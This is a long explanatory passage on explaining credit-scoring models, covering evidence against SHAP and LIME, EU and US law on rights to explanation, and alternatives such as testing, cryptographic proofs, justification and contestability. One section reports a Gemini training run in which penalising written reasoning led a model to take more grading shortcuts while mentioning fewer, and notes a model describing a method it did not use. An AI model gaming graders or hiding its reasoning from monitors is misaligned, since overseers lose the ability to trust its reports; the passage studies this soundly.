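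To test whether explanations also fail outside the worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the model's output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

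This is better evidence than the theorem against using SHAP as a source of advice, because the networks came from ordinary training on real data. It is also some evidence in favour of simpler methods for tabular data, though nobody could tell in advance which datasets they would work on.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should decide exactly what they want to know and then test the model for it directly. They estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark in an X-ray more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of queries needed grows very fast with the number of features. An applicant who wants to know what the decision would be at one particular income needs only one query, as did the clerk who reran the application without the missed payment.

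### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers treat this text as an explanation. It has an advantage over LIME and SHAP because the model can use it to work out the answer. But the text may leave out something that influenced the answer, or describe a method the model did not use, as Claude did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

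To test written reasoning, researchers need cases in which they know what influenced the model, so that they can count how often the text mentions it. Google published such a count in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to get a high mark from the grading program without doing the task properly. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

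- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the text would have seen fewer shortcuts at the end of training than at the start, even though the total had increased.

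This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. But in a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the explanation that the penalty was responsible. The penalty's effect is also unsurprising, since penalising the text discourages the model from mentioning a shortcut but does little to reduce the reward for taking it. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

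A developer may not know how far to trust the reasoning of a model it has already released. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at the time because the test for it did not exist yet. A model with more control over its written reasoning can more easily leave something out.

A bank could make the same mistake with good intentions. If it penalised a language model for mentioning applicants' postcodes, the postcodes would probably disappear from its written reasoning, and the bank might take this as proof that the model had stopped using them. A better test would be to change the postcode in a sample of applications and see whether the decisions change.

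### Where an imperfect explanation is enough

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept the theorems but reply that they apply only when the model could be arbitrarily complex. Leonelli regards instability as built into the whole approach, noting that two nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same. Leonelli argues that an explanation that varies like this is worse than none because it gives a false impression of transparency. That claim is too general, because Günther and colleagues prove that explanations of sufficiently simple models do carry information. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the model.

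Their results suggest that only simple models can have useful explanations, but a model can be simple in this sense without being readable, so the results do not prove Rudin right. Engineers can build a neural network that limits how fast its output changes as its inputs change, and Günther and colleagues cite a 2023 study for the claim that such networks are easier to explain. Nobody could read the network's weights like a scorecard, but the limit would make its counterfactuals informative if the bank also reported the score each one leads to.

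Suppose the bank guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 points for each thousand euros of income. The smallest sufficient income is 42 thousand euros, which gives exactly the required score of 40. If the bank tells the applicant that an income of 44 thousand gives a score of 42, the applicant can work out that any income from 43 to 45 thousand would be enough. The minimum has no such margin, so a bank that wants to give reliable advice should recommend slightly more.

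To use this kind of added information, the applicant has to trust the limit, which someone else has to verify if the model is secret. A strict limit might also make the model less accurate, and the theorems don't establish by how much. A bank that finds the loss too large could still check a range of incomes one by one and report which ones its model approves.

Some uses of explanations don't require a guarantee that they are true to the model. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be a good source of ideas when people explore data or look for errors in software. When LIME's output indicated that a program was sorting posts about religion by the word "Posting", a developer could check this by deleting the word and seeing whether the answer changed. If the explanation had been wrong, the developer would have lost a few minutes. An applicant given a wrong explanation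 might change jobs before finding out it was wrong, unless the bank lets applicants test other figures first.

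## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

None of the main European or US laws on automated decisions requires a bank to use a model whose workings people can follow. Most deal with explainability, because a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant some explanation of the decision. Where the laws require anyone to understand the model, it is usually someone other than the applicant, such as the loan officers who use its scores. The laws differ on whether the applicant still has a right to an explanation if an employee took part in the decision.

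### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

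That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding by themselves. The closest binding provision is Article 15(1)(h), which gives people the right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and likely consequences.

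Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years about what this meant. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, and that companies owed people only a general description of how the system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

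The bank in the loan example could satisfy the narrow reading by telling everyone that it scores income, debt and missed payments and refuses anyone below 40. Only the broader reading would require it to explain why this applicant scored 36. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, judged that views had shifted towards the broader reading before the EU's highest court decided the matter. It cited an opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe, a legal adviser to that court, who thought people should learn both the method of calculation and the reasons for the result.

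### Who makes the decision when a lender buys a score

Pikamäe's opinion concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA for information, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

This argument would have left her without an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision did not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, said it had made no decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Agencies therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions just because a different company sends the refusal.

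The ruling does not cover every score. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is not fully automated, and the right to information about its logic may not apply. European data protection authorities have said in their guidelines that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that token involvement is not enough. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a loan officer meets that standard.

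### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court settled the argument about explanation in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

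That decision was final, but she still received nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided no further information since the ruling. CK then sued the city, and a Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
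- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information. To make that possible, the agency would have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Viennese court had good reason to want the agency's explanation checked. The information CK received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, yet the operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract as a bad credit risk. Either the agency had explained a different calculation from the one behind the refusal, or something else was wrong with its account.

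### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Viennese court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court first compared the wording of Article 15(1)(h) in several EU languages, all equally binding. Where the English text has "meaningful" information, the Dutch uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian a word for "relevant", and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The Court combined the two and held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

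The Court's main argument was that an explanation serves the right to contest an automated decision, which people cannot use properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore read recital 71 together with the binding text and found "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. A general description of the system is not enough to satisfy that right.

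The Court also held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. This limits the company as well as the applicant. According to the judgment, the complexity of a model does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

The company must describe the procedure so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the company used those data. According to the judgment, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court does not use the term, require the method or say how to choose the changes.

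A letter along these lines might satisfy the judgment in the loan example:

> We used three facts about you: an income of €38,000, a debt of €6,000 and one missed payment. Income raises the score, while debt and missed payments lower it. We would have approved the loan if your income had been €42,000, if your debt had been €4,000 or if you had not missed a payment.

A single counterfactual would probably not be enough, because the applicant would not learn from it that the bank had also used the other two facts.

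The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, which also applies to post-hoc explanations. A bank that reports counterfactuals can show that it obtained them by running the model it uses, but if it relies on LIME, it would have to show that LIME's approximation holds for the applicant. The Court did not discuss particular methods, so nobody knows yet how much error a judge would accept.

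The judgment is less helpful to someone who suspects that the explanation is false. The Viennese court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The Court answered that she could verify her own data through the ordinary right of access, and that the agency must explain any difference between the result it had reported to her and the one it had given the operator. But it did not adopt the expert's list or say that she must be able to test the explanation against the model. An applicant can compare the stated income with a payslip, but will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether the bank's model works as the bank says.

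### Trade secrets and other people's data

The expert's proposed list raised a privacy problem because it contained other people's scores. CK might have been able to confirm that the agency had treated her like everyone else, but only by seeing what it had concluded about them. The agency also regarded the formula as a trade secret.

Austrian law would have settled the second problem simply. As a rule, it denied people access to information about their data if disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like this, because a national legislature cannot fix in advance the outcome of a balance that someone has to strike case by case. It set out a procedure instead:

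1. A company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interests against those of the company and the other people.
3. It decides how much the applicant may see, which can be all of the protected information or part of it. The weighing should not end with the applicant receiving no information at all.

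Under this procedure, the applicant receives a plain account of the decision, while the authority or court may receive the formula and the records needed to check that account. The authority must therefore be able to interpret models or have the money to hire someone who can, as the Viennese court did.

For the people in the records, disclosure to an authority is much safer than disclosure to every applicant who asks, because the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy during and after their term. The Viennese court had also suggested giving CK other people's data under pseudonyms, but the Court of Justice did not say whether that would be enough. The procedure also relies on the company to raise the matter, so it does not help when the company fails to notice that an explanation contains someone else's data.

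The procedure may also be too slow for most people. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after CK had won a final decision, and then the case went back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract, so the judgment is likely to matter more by leading companies to change their standard letters.

### New rules for consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has given borrowers in the EU a second right. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a clerk looks at the score and makes the final decision.

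The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment must tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

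This is closer to contestability than the GDPR right alone, because it connects the explanation to a person who can reopen the case. However, the directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, and as a directive it depends on the laws each member state passes to implement it. The review it gives the borrower also does not guarantee a loan.

### The AI Act's two audiences

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between understanding a system and explaining a decision more clearly than the GDPR does. Its two main rules on the subject apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

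Article 13 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to give the deployer instructions. For the bank, the developer might have to tell loan officers what a score of 36 indicates, how accurate the scores are and for which applicants they are less reliable. This is a practical kind of interpretability. A loan officer could have all this information about a neural network without knowing what any of its parts compute.

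Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives affected people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. It does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity.

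BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for Article 86 and that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not quite require this. An explanation such as "The score was one of three things our loan officer considered" describes the system's role but gives the applicant nothing to dispute. How much people must be told will depend largely on how courts interpret the "main elements" of a decision. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so a refused borrower will more often rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 should matter more to people such as job applicants, if an employer uses AI to rank them and a manager then chooses.

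### When the AI Act's rules apply

The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their designated contact points.

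The new regulation postponed the core obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and education, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter (European Commission, *Article 86*), which the Omnibus did not postpone. On its face, the right to explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before developers must give deployers the information they may need to provide an explanation.

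But another amendment may mean that the right applies to almost nothing. For high-risk systems already in use before the core obligations start, the revised Article 111 applies the AI Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Under the article, only the Act's bans on certain practices apply to all such systems regardless of redesign. Read literally, a bank that put its credit model into service in 2026 owes no explanation under Article 86 unless it substantially redesigns the model after 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if their systems stay the same.

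A court could read the exemption more narrowly. The recital explaining it is mainly about sparing developers from new requirements and certification, and explaining a decision to one applicant involves neither. An affected person would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone until a court settles the question.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

The AI changes came from a larger package that the Commission presented in November 2025, and the package's proposals on the GDPR are still pending. One would rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Banks could then automate loan decisions with less legal risk, though they would still have to offer human intervention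 and a way to contest the result.

Another proposal would let companies refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A rejected applicant who wanted the logic behind the decision in order to sue the bank might first have to argue about their motives. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would remain the leading interpretation of Article 15(1)(h), but fewer people might succeed in using it.

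### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. A lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

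These rules require the lender to account only for its decision. They give the applicant no right to learn how the model works, or even how a factor counted against them. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But the lender must give the reasons that the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal one.

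The commentary accepts more than one way of finding the principal reasons. A lender can compare the points that the applicant received for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who passed by a small margin. Suppose that people who just passed the bank's test had an average income of 44,000 euros, a debt of 5,000 euros and 1.4 missed payments, which gives a score of exactly 40. If the averages in the original example are those of all applicants, the two methods produce these differences:

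| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −6 |
| Debt | −2 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −5 | +4 |

The missed payment is the main reason for the refusal under the first method, but it is not a reason at all under the second, which compares the applicant with people who just passed, because those people had missed more payments on average. SHAP explanations depend on a baseline in the same way, but here the official commentary allows both baselines. An applicant whose bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment would have a reason to check the record only if the bank had chosen the first method.

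The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the agency's sample form when the real reason was something else.

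The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B are still in force, so a lender that gives false reasons still breaks the law. But an applicant who argues that an opaque model doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons can no longer rely on the circulars and has to base the argument on the regulation itself.

### California and Colorado

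California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making that go beyond credit to cover significant decisions in areas such as housing, jobs, education, health care and lending. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask what logic the technology used to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output in its decision. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, but in the EU a company that claims secrecy has to show the information to an authority or a court.

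The Californian rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside them if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid the duty to explain by employing someone who meets these conditions, so interpretability for staff becomes a substitute for explanations to the public. The state's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, so a customer refused by a bank will usually have to rely on ECOA.

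Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that provided for a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. The legislature postponed the law in 2025. A newer act, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's deadline.

| Law | Who receives the information | What they receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
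| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person; an authority or court if the company claims secrecy | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force for fully automated decisions |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The borrower | An explanation of the credit assessment, including its logic and risks | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the output | Applies from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
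| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, but may exempt existing systems |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The credit applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | In force |
| California's rules | The affected person | The logic, and how the business used the output | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

### The Uber fine

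Companies risk the largest fines when they automate a decision they should not have automated. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the Dutch authority's summary, which the European Data Protection Board published as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, had submitted the complaints to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

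Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. According to a report carried by Euronext, the grounds for suspicion included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The regulator found that low customer ratings also led to automatic blocks, some of them permanent. CNIL, the French regulator, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because no human took part in them. They seriously affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

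The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. The drivers did not have to show that any particular block was mistaken, or that an explanation of it was false. CNIL notes that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

Uber has stopped the practices the regulator objected to, but it has appealed and no court has given a final ruling. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated decisions to block drivers permanently. The court may therefore have to establish whether a person reviewed those cases before the drivers lost their accounts. Uber's records of who reviewed each case might show this, but an explanation of how the software calculated a driver's rating would not.

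## Whether accountability needs something other than explanation

The drivers who complained about Uber did not have to show how its software had judged them, because the regulator objected that no human had taken part in the decisions. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think accountability can often work this way, without anyone explaining a model. They would rather test models, make companies prove that they follow their own rules, or make companies justify their decisions in ordinary legal terms.

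### Other ways to reach the same goals

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve these aims, so Krishnan thinks people who speak of a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself.

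A regulator that suspects the bank of treating women worse than men can test this without understanding the model. It can compare approval rates for women and men, and check whether women who got loans repaid more often than men who did, which would suggest that the bank held women to a higher standard. The regulator would need this comparison even if it could read the model's formula, because a formula with no term for sex can still disadvantage women through their incomes.

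Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested reliability can matter more than a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use both drugs because experience and trials have shown that the drugs work. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that should work in theory can fail in patients.

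This argument is good when the test resembles the way people will use the model. The tests of the pneumonia models did not, because the test patients with asthma had received intensive care. A trial could have shown what would happen if a hospital sent such patients home, but it would have risked their lives, so reading the model was safer. Lenders have a similar problem, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

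Reliability is also an average. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, it is wrong about one in twenty, and the figure doesn't help those people find out that the bank was wrong about them.

### Proving that the bank followed its own rules

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that companies should be able to prove they apply the same rule to everyone. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, quote their view that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Kroll and colleagues suggest using cryptography instead. For the bank, it could work like this:

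1. Before it decides any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters computed from its formula. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, but the bank cannot change the formula later without the mismatch showing.
2. With each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This lets the applicant confirm that the committed formula, applied to the data on file, gives the stated result, without learning the formula.
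3. A regulator inspects the formula in confidence and checks that it matches the commitment.

The applicant could then be sure that the bank had not used a special formula to reject them. The proof would confirm that an income of 38, a debt of 6 and one missed payment give a score of 36. But it would not show that ten points is a reasonable penalty for a missed payment, or that the applicant had missed one.

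Someone would need the bank's records to find out whether the payment was really missed. Williams and colleagues describe traceability, which means documenting a system's data, development and use so that others can follow what happened. In this case, the bank would record where and when it got the entry about the missed payment and how it matched the entry to the applicant, none of which appears in the formula.

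According to Williams and colleagues, every conception of accountability centers on "answerability", the need to explain or give an account. They break accountability down into questions, including who is accountable, to whom, for what and by which standards. A cryptographic proof makes the bank accountable only for applying its formula consistently.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but its customers gain nothing. Researchers designed methods such as LIME and SHAP mainly for developers. When Górski and others showed lawyers texts in which such tools had marked the passages that mattered most to an AI's classification, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them, because they were used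 to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Górski thinks that a borrower would not know what to do next even with the source code, the weights and the training data.

The alternative comes from a distinction in the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but has to defend it with the facts and the law. Górski thinks many technical explanations are much like a record of which neurons fired in the judge's brain, which nobody expects a court to provide. Górski also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court cannot justify a ruling just by saying that its expert decided the matter, and a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a score.

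A justification in this sense sets out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. The Consumer Credit Directive already requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A bank might therefore write:

> Our records show that you missed a payment on 3 March. We count missed payments because borrowers who have missed one are more likely to miss others. Together with your current income and debt, the missed payment puts the risk above what we accept for a loan of this size.

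Without knowing any of the model's weights, the applicant could argue that the record is wrong, that one missed payment is a poor predictor of future repayment, or that the bank's standard is too strict for a small loan.

Other authors also think the law is concerned with justification. Bordt, Finck and colleagues report a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022). They cite the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who want a justification to reveal the norms behind a decision so that people can challenge those norms. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that explanations can help with audits but are not a sufficient legal foundation for accountability, because a statistical inference does not show that a decision was legitimate.

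However, a justification can be convincing without being the real reason. Górski's own comparison shows this, since a judge's stated reasons may leave out a prejudice that influenced the verdict. If the bank's model had refused the applicant because of their postcode, the bank could still send the letter above. Górski suggests that language models might write justifications, constrained by a layer of logical rules, but fluent software would also make misleading justifications easier to produce. EU law offers some protection, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires an account of the principles "actually applied". A bank may therefore add a justification to a faithful explanation, but should not replace the explanation with it.

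### Recourse and contestability

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) start from what an applicant would need to get a wrong decision reversed. They distinguish this from recourse, where an applicant who was refused a loan accepts that the bank judged them correctly and wants to know what to change. An applicant who contests the refusal believes they would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence that the bank was mistaken. If it was, advising them to earn another 4,000 euros means asking them to make up for the bank's error.

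Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and because it can't know who they are, it accepts a certain level of risk. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with details x will repay, and let τ be the probability that the bank requires. The bank should approve the loan if

p(x) > τ

What it actually does is approve the loan if

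p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information in the bank's file. So the bank can go wrong because its model is inaccurate or because its file is. Even if both are accurate, it may refuse someone who would have repaid, because the details x leave out something important.

They then define four levels of error, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

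| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether this applicant would repay | Facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true details warranted approval at the bank's own level of risk | Wrong data; conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar details | A counterfactual or an anchor, combined with a correct belief about lending |
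| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details | LIME, combined with a correct belief about lending |

Most disputes about automated decisions never reach a court, so the applicant usually has to persuade the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a bank committed to its own principles should concede when an applicant shows an error at one of the top two levels. An error at one of the bottom two levels gives the bank little reason to concede, because most models are wrong about some people.

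### Why an error nearby is not enough

An explanation can reveal a mistake only if the applicant compares it with a belief about how lending ought to work, such as that people with nearly the same details should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual, a LIME explanation or an anchor conflicts with a correct belief, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's.

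Their counterexamples use a model with a single input x, which equals the true probability that the person will repay. The bank lends if the probability is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for values of x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it rises too fast and then falls when it should keep rising. These are its results for five applicants:

| x (true probability) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
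|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

Suppose the applicant at 0.20 receives a counterfactual showing that the model would have approved them at 0.26. The applicant correctly objects that people this similar should get the same decision. The model must therefore be wrong about one of them, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26. If the bank corrected it, both people would be refused.

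LIME's explanation for the applicant at 0.60 is that a higher x lowers the estimate. This accurately describes the model but is obviously wrong about borrowers. The model's estimates near this applicant are too high, but its decisions are correct for every applicant within 0.1 of 0.60. An anchor for the applicant at 0.55 might be the rule that the model approves everyone from 0.26 to 0.75. Someone who knows that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan can conclude that the model makes mistakes, for instance at 0.49, but the approval at 0.55 is still right.

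The applicant's beliefs about lending may also be wrong. A bank can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues add that a very high income sometimes goes with unstable self-employment, so a higher income is not always better.

They also tried the methods on a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree of unlimited depth rejected one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. According to the counterfactual, the tree would have approved a slightly larger loan of 1,382. LIME also gave a larger loan as a factor that improved this applicant's chances. The theorems imply that neither explanation proves the refusal was wrong.

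The applicant would still have had good reason to complain. The tree was right about only 68% of the test cases. Since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks, the bank would have been right more often by approving everyone. The explanations could have led someone to check the tree's accuracy, and its low accuracy would have been a strong argument against using it for anybody.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

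Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. The most technical is a conflict between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 20 models in the same way on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All 20 perform well, but 14 refuse this applicant and 6 approve.

Only one decision can be correct. If it is approval, 14 of the 20 models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 6 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

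chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

The conflict is better evidence that the result was arbitrary than that it was a mistake. The 6 approvals do not mean the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because those 6 models are the mistaken ones if refusal is correct. If a bank approved applicants whenever a few models disagreed with a refusal, it would in effect be lowering its pass mark. Conflicts are likely for anyone close to the pass mark, as this applicant is. A conflict is more worrying when models give the same person very different scores, because it means that the data provide little information about people like them.

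Applicants can also bring up facts that aren't among the model's inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who responds to software that has flagged them for cheating by producing early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. A professor would take these into account, but a model with fixed inputs can't. The loan applicant might show that they missed the payment while unconscious in hospital. The score of 36 would still be correct under the formula, which has no input for why someone missed a payment.

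The best possible decisions based on more evidence are provably wrong no more often, on average, than the best possible decisions based on less. This theorem supports listening to loan applicants, but it doesn't tell the bank how much weight to give a letter from a hospital. The bank has no data on borrowers with such letters, so it has to negotiate that weight with the applicant. No amount of evidence would prevent every mistake, because nobody could identify an applicant who looks certain to default but will later win the lottery and repay.

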